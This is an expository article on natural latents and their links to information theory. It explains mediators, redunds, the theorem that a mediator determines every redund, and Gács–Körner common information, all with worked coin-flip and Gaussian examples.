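# Natural Latents and Their Relatives in Information Theory: Common Information, Sufficient Statistics and Redundancy

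## The question, the vocabulary and five test cases

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that appears in a model of some data but that nobody observes directly. For example, an observer can see the rolls of a die and infer its bias. Two observers can agree on every prediction about the rolls and still disagree about what produces them. In the opening example of the online essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a series of numbers as independent rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network with messy internals. Whenever they try to set up a bet, they offer roughly equal odds. Does Bob's network have to contain the bias in Alice's model somewhere? More generally, which hidden variables must two observers have in common, given only that their predictions match?

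Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make the question precise in *Natural Latents*. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the world, and both models predict the same joint distribution over at least two observables, X1 and X2. Alice's model also has a latent Λᴬ, and Bob's has a latent Λᴮ. The agents may disagree about everything outside the observables, but they must agree on how to divide the data into X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses to explain the dependence between X1 and X2. Their answer is that she can when hers is a natural latent, meaning that it accounts for all of that dependence and can be determined from either observable alone. Information theorists have studied each half of this definition since the 1970s, as Wyner common information and Gács–Körner common information.

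In this set-up each agent has a model of both observables. In some of the literature, each agent instead sees only one. For example, in *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, another online essay, Alice and Bob watch the same room, each through a different camera. The mathematics is the same because it concerns only the joint distribution of the two feeds, but "either observable alone determines the latent" now means that each person can work out the latent from their own feed.

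Philosophers of science have long worried that matching predictions might leave hidden structure open. W. V. O. Quine popularised this worry in the 1970s, arguing that different theories can make exactly the same testable predictions by quite different internal means. In practice, concepts often seem to coincide. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible referents before hearing it, and that engineers can often merge different neural networks, which suggests similar internal representations. Such observations make convergence look like the usual outcome, but they do not guarantee it for any particular concept. A scientist who hopes that a concept will survive into the next theory, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity, would want that guarantee.

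Two observers can make the same predictions using different latents. Suppose a box holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice, giving X1 and X2. Alice's latent Λᴬ is which coin was drawn. Her model gives two heads the probability ½(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41, two tails the same, and each of the mixed outcomes 0.09. Bob doesn't know about the box. His latent Λᴮ is a hidden state, heads or tails with equal probability, which the first toss always matches and the second matches 82% of the time. His model gives the same four probabilities, so repeating the procedure, however many times, cannot produce evidence for one model over the other.

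### Measuring uncertainty and dependence

Comparing Alice's latent with Bob's requires a few quantities from information theory. Yu and Tan (2022) give the standard definitions in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, using base-2 logarithms so that the unit is the bit.

The entropy of a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over its possible values. It is the average number of bits per outcome needed to store a long record of X with the best possible compression. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.469 bits because its outcomes are more predictable.

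The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It equals the entropy of X given each value of Y, averaged with weights equal to the probabilities of those values. In the box example, H(X1) = 1 because heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss when the coin is unknown. Knowing the coin reduces the uncertainty to H(X1|Λᴬ) = 0.469.

Mutual information is the size of that fall, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). It is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. It also equals the average of log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))], a formula that still works for continuous variables, where ordinary entropy is infinite. The coin and the first toss have a mutual information of 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The second toss matches the first with probability 0.82, so seeing the first leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty about the second, and I(X1;X2)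 = 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y when Z is already known. For example, an observer who has seen only the second toss has 0.680 bits of uncertainty about the first. Learning which coin was tossed reduces this to 0.469 bits, so the coin's identity provides I(X1;Λᴬ|X2) = 0.211 bits of information about the first toss beyond what the second toss provides.

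Two variables are conditionally independent given a third when their joint distribution factors for every value of that third variable, p(x1,x2|λ) = p(x1|λ) p(x2|λ), or equivalently when I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0. The tosses are conditionally independent given the coin. If it is the 90% coin, the probability of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and seeing one toss doesn't help in guessing the other. The tosses are also conditionally independent given Bob's hidden state, but trivially, because his state determines the first toss.

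A variable Y is a function of X when X determines its value, which for discrete variables means H(Y|X) = 0. The number of heads is a function of the pair of tosses. Alice's coin is not a function of Bob's hidden state. If his state is heads, her coin is the 90% one with probability 0.9, so H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) = 0.469. H(Λᴮ|Λᴬ) is also 0.469. Alice and Bob agree on every prediction, and each has a latent that explains all the dependence between the tosses, but neither could reliably translate the other's latent into their own.

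Wentworth and Lorell use H(Y|X) to measure how far Y is from being a function of X, so that a small value counts as "approximately a function". But H(Y|X) can never exceed H(Y), so a variable that hardly ever changes counts as approximately a function of any other variable. For example, if Y is the toss of a coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses, H(Y) is about 0.011 bits, so H(Y|X) is at most about 0.011 bits whatever X is. The size of an error is therefore meaningful only relative to the entropy of the latent it belongs to.

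### An amount shared and a thing shared

The two tosses share 0.320 bits of information, but no variable with 0.320 bits of entropy is present in both. A toss has two outcomes, so any function of it is either constant or equivalent to the toss itself. Since the tosses disagree 18% of the time, no non-constant function of X1 can always equal a function of X2. The coin explains the whole dependence, but it has 0.742 bits of information about the pair of tosses (their joint entropy is 1.680 bits, of which 0.938 remain once one knows the coin). That is more than twice the information the tosses have about each other.

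Mutual information is a difference between two entropies, each an average over a table of probabilities, so its definition does not provide a random variable. *Common information revisited* (Razenshteyn, 2011) explains that it measures how many fewer bits it takes to send one message when the sender and recipient both already know the other message. For example, sending a long series of first tosses takes about 0.680 bits per toss when both already have the second tosses, and 1 bit per toss when the recipient does not have them.

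Razenshteyn also describes a delivery problem that uses message lengths to show the difference between an amount of shared information and a separable thing. A sender has to get a long series of X1 values to one recipient and the matching X2 values to another, using one common message that goes to both and a private message for each. If the shared information were separable, the common message could consist of exactly that information. For the tosses, the common message would take 0.320 bits per pair and each private message 0.680, which adds up to the joint entropy of 1.680, the smallest possible total. Péter Gács and János Körner showed that this split is impossible unless the joint distribution is degenerate in a specific sense. Their paper, "Common information is far less than mutual information", appeared in the journal *Problems of Control and Information Theory* in 1973.

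Later work has mostly confirmed how general the gap is. Muchnik (1998), in *On common information*, proved a version for individual strings rather than random variables, and described pairs whose common information "can not be materialized". *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) derives more compactly the exact condition under which the extractable amount equals the mutual information. *A Logarithmic Decomposition for Information* (2023) gives perhaps the clearest picture, by cutting the entropy of each variable into small pieces. The mutual information of X1 and X2 is the total of the pieces that lie in both, while their Gács–Körner common information is the largest part of that overlap that is exactly the content of some variable. Usually most of the overlap corresponds to no variable.

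With three variables, entropies can miss even more of the structure. *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (2016) presents two systems of three variables, each variable with four possible values, that agree on every standard entropy and mutual information. In the first, each pair of variables shares a private fair bit, and nothing else connects them. In the second, all three variables share one fair bit, and each also contains one of three other bits, any two of which determine the third. In both systems each variable has 2 bits of entropy, each pair has 3 bits, and all three together have 3 bits. Only the second system has a bit common to all three variables, so the entropies alone don't determine whether a common variable exists.

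### Five test cases

Five small systems, A to E, are simple enough for exact work and differ in what, if anything, their parts hold in common.

**Case A: a shared bit with private noise.** Let V, U1 and U2 be independent fair bits, and let X1 = (V, U1) and X2 = (V, U2). Each observable has 2 bits of entropy, and knowing one leaves only the other's private bit uncertain, so I(X1;X2) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. V is the shared bit, so the mutual information equals the entropy of an actual variable that X1 and X2 have in common. Yu and Tan motivate this structure with two collections of images, one of airplanes and one of unicorns, all against a blue sky. The obvious candidate for the common information is the description of the sky.

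**Case B: a noisy copy.** Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy of it that is wrong with probability 0.1. The outcomes 00 and 11 have probability 0.45 each, and 01 and 10 have 0.05 each. The mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Information theorists call this a doubly symmetric binary source, because swapping the two variables, or swapping 0 and 1, leaves the distribution unchanged. The coin from the box and a single toss of it have this joint distribution, and two tosses of the coin form the same kind of source with an error rate of 0.18.

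**Case C: two Gaussian variables.** Let X1 and X2 each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ between them. Knowing X1 reduces the variance of X2 from 1 to 1 − ρ², and each fourfold reduction in variance corresponds to one bit, so I(X1;X2) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). The Gaussian results in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026), which compares redundancy measures, also rely on this formula. The mutual information is 0.208 bits at ρ = 0.5 and 1.198 bits at ρ = 0.9, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. At ρ ≈ 0.866 it is 1 bit, the same as in case A, but the Gaussian pair has no counterpart of V. Yu and Tan note that the Gács–Körner common information is zero for both the Gaussian pair and the noisy copy.

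**Case D: two runs of one coin.** A coin has an unknown bias Λ, and before any flips every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Someone flips it n times and records the run as X1, then flips it another n times and records X2. Wentworth and Lorell work through this case with n = 1000. For a particular first run with a heads and a particular second run with b heads, the joint probability is

p(x1,x2) = (a+b)! (2n−a−b)! / (2n+1)!

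With n = 1, the probability of two heads is 1/3, and the probability of heads followed by tails is 1/6. For any n, each possible number of heads in a run, from 0 to n, has the same probability, 1/(n+1). The runs are independent given the bias. Either run gives an estimate of the bias with an error of order 1/√n, about 0.03 for a thousand flips, but no finite run gives the bias exactly. Unlike the box with its two coins, this system has a latent with a continuum of values, and long enough runs can estimate it to any desired precision.

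**Case E: two bits and their exclusive-or.** Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 be 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. The triples 000, 011, 101 and 110 each have probability 1/4. *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021) uses the same structure with two dice, where the three variables are the parity of each die and the parity of their sum. Any two of the variables are independent, and any two determine the third. Conditioning has the opposite effect here from the one in the box of coins, because learning X3 makes the independent bits X1 and X2 completely dependent.

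## Natural latents and the theorem that makes them shared

In the box example, Alice's coin explained all the dependence between the two tosses but was not a function of Bob's hidden state. The coin is not a natural latent, because nobody can tell from a single toss which coin produced it. The definition of a natural latent has an exact form, which few real systems satisfy, and an approximate form, which measures in bits how far each condition is from holding.

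### Mediators and redunds

A latent Λ is a mediator if X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. The mediation error of any latent, I(X1;X2|Λ), is the dependence between X1 and X2 that it leaves unexplained. A constant latent has error I(X1;X2). The latent Λ = X1 has zero error, because an observer who knows X1 can't learn more about it from X2.

A latent Λ is a redund if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the observables are small patches of a picture of a bike, and the redund is the bike's colour, which a viewer can tell from any one patch. The redundancy errors are H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2).

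A mediator must include everything that X1 and X2 share, even partially, but it can also include unrelated information, such as the result of a die roll. A redund can include only what is fully present in both variables, and it remains a redund if part of it is discarded. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so it includes everything the variables share and nothing that is not fully present in both.

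In case A, the shared bit V is an exact natural latent because each observable contains V and the remaining private bits are independent given V. Cases B, C and D have no exact natural latent. In all three, every value of X1 can occur with every value of X2, so a function of X1 can always equal a function of X2 only if both are constant. A constant cannot mediate between observables that depend on each other. In *Natural Latents: The Math*, their first essay on the subject, Wentworth and Lorell made the general point that if no combination of values has probability zero, an exact natural latent exists only when the observables are independent. The natural latents in interesting examples are therefore nearly always approximate.

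### The deterministic and stochastic versions

The redundancy error H(Λ|X1) belongs to the deterministic version of the definition, in which each observable must determine the value of Λ. The stochastic version requires only that, once one observable is known, the other adds no information about Λ. Its redundancy errors are I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2). Since I(Λ;X2|X1) is at most H(Λ|X1), every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors that are no larger.

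The converse fails, most simply because a latent can include noise. In case A, let Λ consist of V and an unrelated fair coin toss. Neither observable gives any information about the toss, even when the other is known, so the stochastic errors are zero. But the toss stays uncertain, so H(Λ|X1) = 1 bit. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives a similar example, in which one observer's latent is the bias of a coin and another's is the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on a date in 2033.

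A latent can also be uncertain without containing anything irrelevant. A reader of the online essay *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave the example of a bathroom's temperature, where the observables are whether the mirror has fogged up and whether the person in front of it has goose pimples. Once that person has looked at the mirror, they learn almost nothing more about the temperature from their skin, but they still don't know what it is. A deterministic latent here would be whether the temperature is on the side of the threshold where the mirror fogs. As another reader pointed out, this works only if goose pimples appear at roughly the same threshold.

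For the coin in case D, the deterministic error is infinite because no finite run fixes all the digits of the bias. The stochastic error is about half a bit, because a second run of the same length halves the variance of the estimate and so reduces the uncertainty about the bias by half a bit. This holds for long runs of any length, so increasing each run from a thousand flips to a million would not reduce the error.

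*Natural Latents: The Math*, from December 2023, used stochastic natural latents. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, from July 2024, showed that assuming from the start that each observable nearly determines the latent shortens the proofs and improves the bounds. A March 2025 version of the paper returned to stochastic latents, and the September 2025 version settled on deterministic ones. Until August 2026, it was an open question whether every approximate stochastic natural latent has a comparably good deterministic counterpart.

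### A mediator determines every redund

The central theorem concerns two latents over the same observables. Suppose that Λ is a mediator with mediation error at most δ, and that Λ′ is a redund with redundancy error at most ε on each side. Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ δ + 2ε

In the exact case both errors are zero, so Λ′ is a function of Λ. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe between X1 and X2. Information can pass between them only through the pipe, so any information present at both ends must also be in the pipe.

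The proof takes a few lines. It begins by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that X1 would remove and a part that would remain:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1)

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), because knowing Λ as well can only reduce uncertainty on average, and H(Λ′|X1) is at most ε. The other term needs more work. X1 has at least as much information about the pair (Λ′,X2) as about Λ′ alone, which gives

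I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ)

The chain rule for mutual information then separates the contribution of X2 from whatever Λ′ adds to it:

I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2)

The term I(X2;X1|Λ) is the mediation error of Λ, at most δ. The remaining term can't exceed the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ and X2, H(Λ′|Λ,X2), which is at most H(Λ′|X2) and so at most ε. Adding the three bounds gives δ + 2ε.

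If the redundancy errors on the two sides differ, the same steps give the bound δ + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2). The proof uses only how each latent relates to the observables, so the bound holds whatever the joint distribution of Λ and Λ′ is. This matters for Alice and Bob because neither one's model contains the other's latent. Each model fixes the distribution of the observables and how its own latent depends on them, but nothing fixes the joint distribution of the two latents.

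The published proof uses diagrams instead of entropies. Wentworth and Lorell start from a network in which arrows run from Λ to X1 and to X2. They attach one copy of Λ′ to X1 and another to X2, each of which adds at most ε of error, and then delete X1 and X2. In the remaining network, the two copies of Λ′ are independent given Λ, which is possible only if Λ determines Λ′.

With stochastic redundancy, the theorem needs an extra assumption and its conclusion is weaker. In case A, let R be an unrelated fair coin and let Λ be the pair (V,R), which is an exact mediator. Let Λ′ be 0 if R equals the private bit U1 and 1 otherwise. Because R is random, Λ′ is independent of both observables, so its stochastic redundancy errors are zero. But R and Λ′ together determine U1, so Λ′ adds one bit of information about X1 to what Λ gives.

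To exclude such cases, the March 2025 version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper requires Λ and Λ′ to be independent given the observables. Alice can always arrange this by discarding her latent and drawing a new one from its distribution given the observables, with fresh randomness. The same argument then gives I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ) ≤ δ + 2ε. Λ′ adds almost no information about the observables to what Λ provides, but Λ need not determine Λ′, since Λ′ may contain its own noise.

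### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent can play either part in the theorem. Suppose Λ is natural, with mediation error δ and redundancy error ε.

Because Λ is a redund, it is approximately a function of any other mediator M. If M has mediation error δ_M, then H(Λ|M) ≤ δ_M + 2ε. In the exact case, every mediator determines Λ, so Λ is the smallest mediator.

Because Λ is a mediator, it approximately determines any other redund R. If R has redundancy error ε_R, then H(R|Λ) ≤ δ + 2ε_R. In the exact case, Λ is the largest redund, because any variable that can be computed from X1 alone and also from X2 alone is a function of Λ.

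If two latents are both natural, each approximately determines the other. In the exact case they are the same variable with different labels. For example, one agent may write the shared bit of case A as 0 or 1 and another as "day" or "night", but a fixed one-to-one mapping converts between them.

Uniqueness doesn't depend on having both properties. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* defines a minimal mediator as a mediator that is approximately a function of every other mediator. Any two minimal mediators are therefore approximately functions of each other, since both are mediators. But a minimal mediator may not exist. Wentworth and Lorell observe that a largest redund sometimes exists where no natural latent does, and for exact redunds it is the object that Gács and Körner studied in 1973.

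### When Alice's latent is a function of Bob's

Wentworth and Lorell's translatability theorem applies these results to Alice and Bob. Alice can guarantee that her mediator Λᴬ is a function of Bob's mediator Λᴮ, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

The "if" direction follows from the result about smallest mediators. Λᴬ is a redund and Λᴮ is a mediator, so Λᴮ determines Λᴬ. When Λᴮ mediates only approximately, with error δ_B, Λᴬ has at most δ_B + 2ε bits of entropy given Λᴮ.

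Wentworth and Lorell prove the "only if" direction by letting Bob's latent be X1 or X2, since each is a mediator. If Alice's guarantee covers every mediator, then Λᴬ must be a function of X1 and also a function of X2. Λᴬ is therefore a redund, and since it is a mediator by assumption, it is a natural latent. The approximate version works the same way. If Λᴬ has at most ε bits of entropy given any exact mediator, then its redundancy errors are at most ε.

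Bob's model of the two tosses used the first toss, X1, as its latent, so the entropy of Alice's coin given his state is its entropy given X1, which is 0.469 bits. A better description of the coin would not have helped her, because the problem is her choice of latent.

The bound δ_B + 2ε does not include Alice's own mediation error. Her guarantee depends only on the redundancy of her latent and the mediation of Bob's, so her latent could be translatable and still explain almost nothing. Even a constant would satisfy the guarantee, because a constant is a function of anything. If Λᴬ is also a mediator, then any redund in Bob's model is a function of it.

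The guarantee is also one-way. In case A, Bob may use all of X1 as his latent. Alice's V is then a function of his latent, but his is not a function of hers, because it includes the private bit U1. The theorem also doesn't provide a method for finding the function that takes Λᴮ to Λᴬ. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agents' predictions match and that they divide the world in the same way.

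### The median of a thousand flips

The coin in case D is a numerical example. Wentworth and Lorell imagine that Carol makes two runs of 1,000 flips and takes the median of each. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the median is the majority result (they count a tie as heads). The bias is an exact mediator. The median is approximately a redund, because both runs will almost certainly have the same majority unless the bias is close to one half.

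Let Λ′ be the median of the first run. The first run determines it exactly, so H(Λ′|X1) = 0. To find H(Λ′|X2), suppose the second run has b heads. The probability that the first run has a heads is

p(a|b) = (n+1) · C(n,a) · C(n,b) · (a+b)! (2n−a−b)! / (2n+1)!

where C(n,a) is the number of ways to place a heads among n flips. Summing this over a ≥ 500 gives the probability that the first run's majority is heads, and hence the uncertainty about Λ′ for that value of b. If b = 600, the chance of a tails majority in the first run is negligible. If b = 520, about 0.7 bits of uncertainty remain, and if b = 500 almost a full bit does. Averaging over all 1,001 equally likely values of b gives 0.058 bits.

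A rough estimate gives a similar result. The median is uncertain only when the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half, the typical error of an estimate from a thousand flips. The bias has a prior probability of about 0.06 of lying in this range, and when it does, the uncertainty is at most one bit.

With δ = 0 and ε = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the median has at most 2ε, or about 0.12 bits, of entropy given the bias. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate improves this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero; Wentworth and Lorell leave this as an exercise. The true value is lower, at about 0.041 bits, because the bias predicts the first run's majority better than the second run, which has its own sampling noise. All three numbers are small compared with the median's one bit of entropy.

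So Carol's median passes the redundancy test, and she can expect to be able to translate it into the terms of anyone who explains the coin completely. But it is far from a natural latent, because the two runs have about 3.9 bits of mutual information and the median accounts for less than one. The table gives the errors in bits for the median and some other candidates at n = 1,000. For redundancy, it gives the larger of the two sides' errors.

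| Latent | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy error | Stochastic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Median of the first run | 2.9 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| First run's share of heads, rounded down to a tenth | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Exact number of heads in the first run | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Total number of heads in both runs | 5.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| The bias | 0 | infinite | 0.5 |

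Recording the first run's share of heads more finely explains more of the dependence, but makes the latent harder to recover from the second run. The total number of heads is a worse mediator than a constant, even though it looks like the best available estimate of the bias. Given the total, the number of heads in one run determines the number in the other, so conditioning on the total creates new dependence. *Natural Latents: The Math* makes the same point about the average frequencies over many rolls of a die, which together with all the rolls but one reveal the last roll. A bias drawn at random from its distribution given the rolls avoids the problem, because the small noise in the draw hides the exact count. Wentworth and Lorell consider this problem the source of the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents.

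### Temperature and the bias of a die

Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The observables are the detailed states of two separate chunks of the gas, each small but containing a great many molecules. Someone who measures either chunk can estimate the temperature very precisely, so temperature is approximately a redund. Molecular chaos erases other traces of what one chunk was doing before they reach the other, so the chunks should be approximately independent given the temperature. (The 2023 essay uses temperature and pressure together.)

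The example is meant to show that a familiar scientific concept can have the properties that guarantee translation. Suppose another physicist's latent is the complete history of every molecule between the two chunks. If that history explains the dependence between the chunks, it must approximately determine the temperature, even if the physicist doesn't have the concept of temperature. Conversely, any fact that both chunks reveal, such as whether the gas is above 50°C, must be approximately a function of temperature and pressure. The argument is qualitative, since Wentworth and Lorell don't calculate either error for the gas, and they expect the chunks to be independent on physical grounds but don't derive this.

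They suggest that the gas over time is an instance of a more general pattern. Over a long interval, some random processes almost never change one part of their state and thoroughly scramble another part. The starting and final states then agree about the conserved part and are approximately independent given it, so the conserved part is approximately a natural latent between the two times.

How well the die's bias works as a natural latent depends on the choice of observables. If each of 1,000 rolls is a separate observable, no single roll gives much information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell note that two flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent for this reason. If the rolls are grouped into two runs of 500, each run is enough to estimate the bias well, and the bias becomes a much better candidate for a natural latent.

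Even so, the half-bit error of the coin's bias doesn't vanish for large samples, and a six-sided die, which has five probabilities free to vary, has a stochastic redundancy error of about 2.5 bits. Two equal chunks of gas that give independent estimates of a temperature would also leave an error of half a bit. But as the sample grows, the error shrinks relative to the information that the observables share. A chunk of 10²⁰ molecules determines the temperature to roughly one part in ten billion, or about 33 bits of information, compared with an error of half a bit.

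## Gács–Körner common information, or what both observers can compute alone

An exact natural latent is always the largest redund, but most pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. Every pair with finitely many possible values has a largest redund, though it may be a constant. Finding it requires knowing only which pairs of values can occur together.

### The common part

*Gács-Körner Common Information*, a page in the documentation of the Python information theory package dit, illustrates the quantity with a game. Two players know the joint distribution of X1 and X2 but can't communicate. In each round, one learns the value of X1, the other learns the value of X2, and each writes down a symbol. The symbols must always match, and the players want them to have as much entropy as possible.

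In the page's example, X1 and X2 each take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each, and (2,2) and (3,3) have probability 1/4 each. A player who sees a 2 knows that the other has also seen a 2, and likewise for 3. A player who sees a 0 or a 1 knows only that the other has seen a 0 or a 1. The best plan is for both players to write "a" for 0 or 1, "b" for 2 and "c" for 3. These symbols have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so their entropy is 1.5 bits.

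The general solution uses a graph with one point for each value of X1, one for each value of X2, and an edge between x1 and x2 whenever the pair has positive probability. Two points belong to the same connected component if a path of edges links them. The common part of X1 and X2, written W, is the label of the component that contains their values. The example has three components, corresponding to "a", "b" and "c".

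The common part W is a redund, because each value of X1 or X2 belongs to only one component, so either observable alone determines the label. It is also the largest redund, in the sense that every redund is a function of W. If f1(X1) always equals f2(X2), then f1(x1) = f2(x2) on every edge, because each edge joins a pair of values that can occur together. The shared value is therefore constant on each component, which makes it a function of W.

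The Gács–Körner common information C_GK is the entropy of W. Since W is a function of each observable, the mutual information splits into two terms:

I(X1;X2) = H(W) + I(X1;X2|W)

So C_GK is at most the mutual information, and the two are equal exactly when W is a mediator, and hence a natural latent. They are equal in the example, where X1 and X2 are independent within each component. If the probabilities of (0,0) and (1,1) change to 3/16 and those of (0,1) and (1,0) to 1/16, the graph stays the same. C_GK is therefore still 1.5 bits, but the mutual information rises to 1.594 bits. W is still the largest redund, but it leaves 0.094 bits of dependence unexplained, so this pair has no exact natural latent.

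Yu and Tan give an equivalent description using a random walk. The walk starts at a value of X1, moves to a value of X2 drawn from its distribution given X1, then to a new value of X1 drawn given that X2, and so on. It can reach every value in its own component and no others. The common part is what the walk never changes about its starting point, namely which component it is in.

### What every mediator must determine

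If we know only that Bob's latent explains the dependence between X1 and X2, the common part is exactly what the latent must contain. That is, a variable Z is a function of every exact mediator if and only if Z is a function of the common part.

Suppose Z is a function of W. Then Z is a redund, and since a mediator determines every redund, every mediator determines Z. Conversely, suppose every mediator determines Z. X1 and X2 are both mediators, so Z is a function of X1 and also a function of X2. Z is therefore a redund, and every redund is a function of W.

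Wentworth and Lorell use the same two trivial mediators in their translatability theorem, which also requires Alice's latent to explain all the dependence. Without that requirement, the result also covers pairs that have no natural latent. In the modified example, Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines W, even though W doesn't explain all the dependence. C_GK is the largest number of bits that she can be certain Bob's latent determines.

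In case A, two values are joined exactly when they have the same shared bit V, so there are two components, labeled by V. C_GK is 1 bit, equal to the mutual information, and every mediator determines V.

In case B, the noisy copy, the graph is connected, so C_GK is zero and no non-constant variable is certain to be in Bob's latent.

The graph doesn't work directly for the Gaussian pair in case C, because a continuous variable takes any particular value with probability zero. The definition through functions still applies, and C_GK is again zero for every correlation strictly between −1 and 1. The proof uses maximal correlation, defined below.

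### Latents that contain randomness

The results so far cover redunds that each observable determines completely. The double Markov property extends them to latents that are redundant only in the stochastic sense. If both stochastic redundancy errors of Λ are exactly zero, then Λ depends on the observables only through their common part W, that is, I(Λ;X1,X2|W) = 0.

The proof follows the edges of the graph again. If I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0, then p(λ|x1,x2) = p(λ|x1) for every pair that can occur. If I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0 too, then p(λ|x1,x2) also equals p(λ|x2), so p(λ|x1) = p(λ|x2) whenever an edge joins x1 to x2. All the values in a component therefore give the same distribution for Λ, and an observer who knows the component can't learn anything more about Λ from the data.

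*Double Markovity for quantum systems* (2026) includes a version for real-valued variables, which replaces the graph with a pair of functions. Let g1(x1) be the conditional distribution of Λ given X1 = x1, and let g2(x2) be the same for X2 = x2. When the redundancy errors are zero, g1(X1) = g2(X2) with probability one, so this conditional distribution is a redund.

A latent with zero redundancy errors therefore has at most C_GK bits of information about the observables. Yu and Tan credit Rudolf Ahlswede and Körner with observing that C_GK is exactly the maximum. In case A, the latent made up of V and an unrelated coin toss has two bits of entropy, but only one of them is about the data. In cases B, C and D, a latent with zero redundancy errors is independent of the data.

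A latent of this kind also has a mediation error of at least I(X1;X2) − C_GK. For the noisy copy, this bound is the full mutual information of 0.531 bits, so a perfectly redundant latent explains no more of the dependence than a constant does.

### One per cent of noise

Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 an exact copy. The graph has two separate edges, so C_GK and the mutual information are both 1 bit. Now suppose a fresh random bit replaces X2 with probability 0.01. Half of these replacements match X1, so X2 differs from X1 0.5% of the time. The mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but C_GK falls to zero because a 0 can now occur with a 1, which connects the two components. Even a replacement probability of one in a billion would reduce C_GK to zero.

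This is why Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, describe the quantity as vanishing for most distributions of practical interest. Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014), in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, point out that C_GK is a discontinuous function of the joint distribution, whereas Wyner's common information is continuous. A small enough change in the probabilities can add edges to the graph but can't remove any, because positive probabilities stay positive. Components can therefore merge but not split, so such a change can destroy a common part but not create one.

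The discontinuity also means that no finite amount of data can establish that a common part exists. A pair of values with a probability of one in ten million will probably not appear in a million observations, yet one such pair is enough to merge two components. C_GK is positive only if certain combinations of values are impossible. It can be reasonable to claim this when it follows from how a system works, for example when two files contain the same header, but observed frequencies alone don't support it.

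The double Markov property is equally sensitive. In the example with 1% noise, take X1 itself as the latent. Its stochastic redundancy errors are 0 and 0.045 bits, yet it has a full bit of information about the data, where a latent with zero errors would have none. For a latent with redundancy errors ε1 and ε2, the general bound is

I(Λ;X1,X2) ≤ I(X1;X2) + ε1 + ε2

In the example the right-hand side is 0.955 + 0.045, exactly one bit, so the bound can't be improved in general. The bound uses the mutual information where the exact result has C_GK. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), which works with individual strings instead of random variables, asks whether some suitable notion of common information could replace the mutual information in a bound of this kind.

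Although Alice loses certainty, she loses much less than the drop in C_GK suggests. X1 is still approximately a redund, because X2 leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. The approximate version of the theorem on mediators and redunds then implies that any exact mediator determines X1 to within 0.045 bits.

### Maximal correlation

C_GK is zero both for two independent bits and for a bit paired with a copy that is wrong one time in a billion. These cases are distinguished by maximal correlation, which is the highest possible Pearson correlation between a non-constant function of X1 and a non-constant function of X2. It is zero when the observables are independent and never exceeds 1.

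Maximal correlation is easy to calculate for variables with finitely many values. It is the second-largest singular value of the matrix with entries p(x1,x2)/√(p(x1)p(x2)), as Drach, Berg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Maximal correlation under cardinality constraints*, so no search over functions is necessary. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. The largest is always 1 and corresponds to constant functions.

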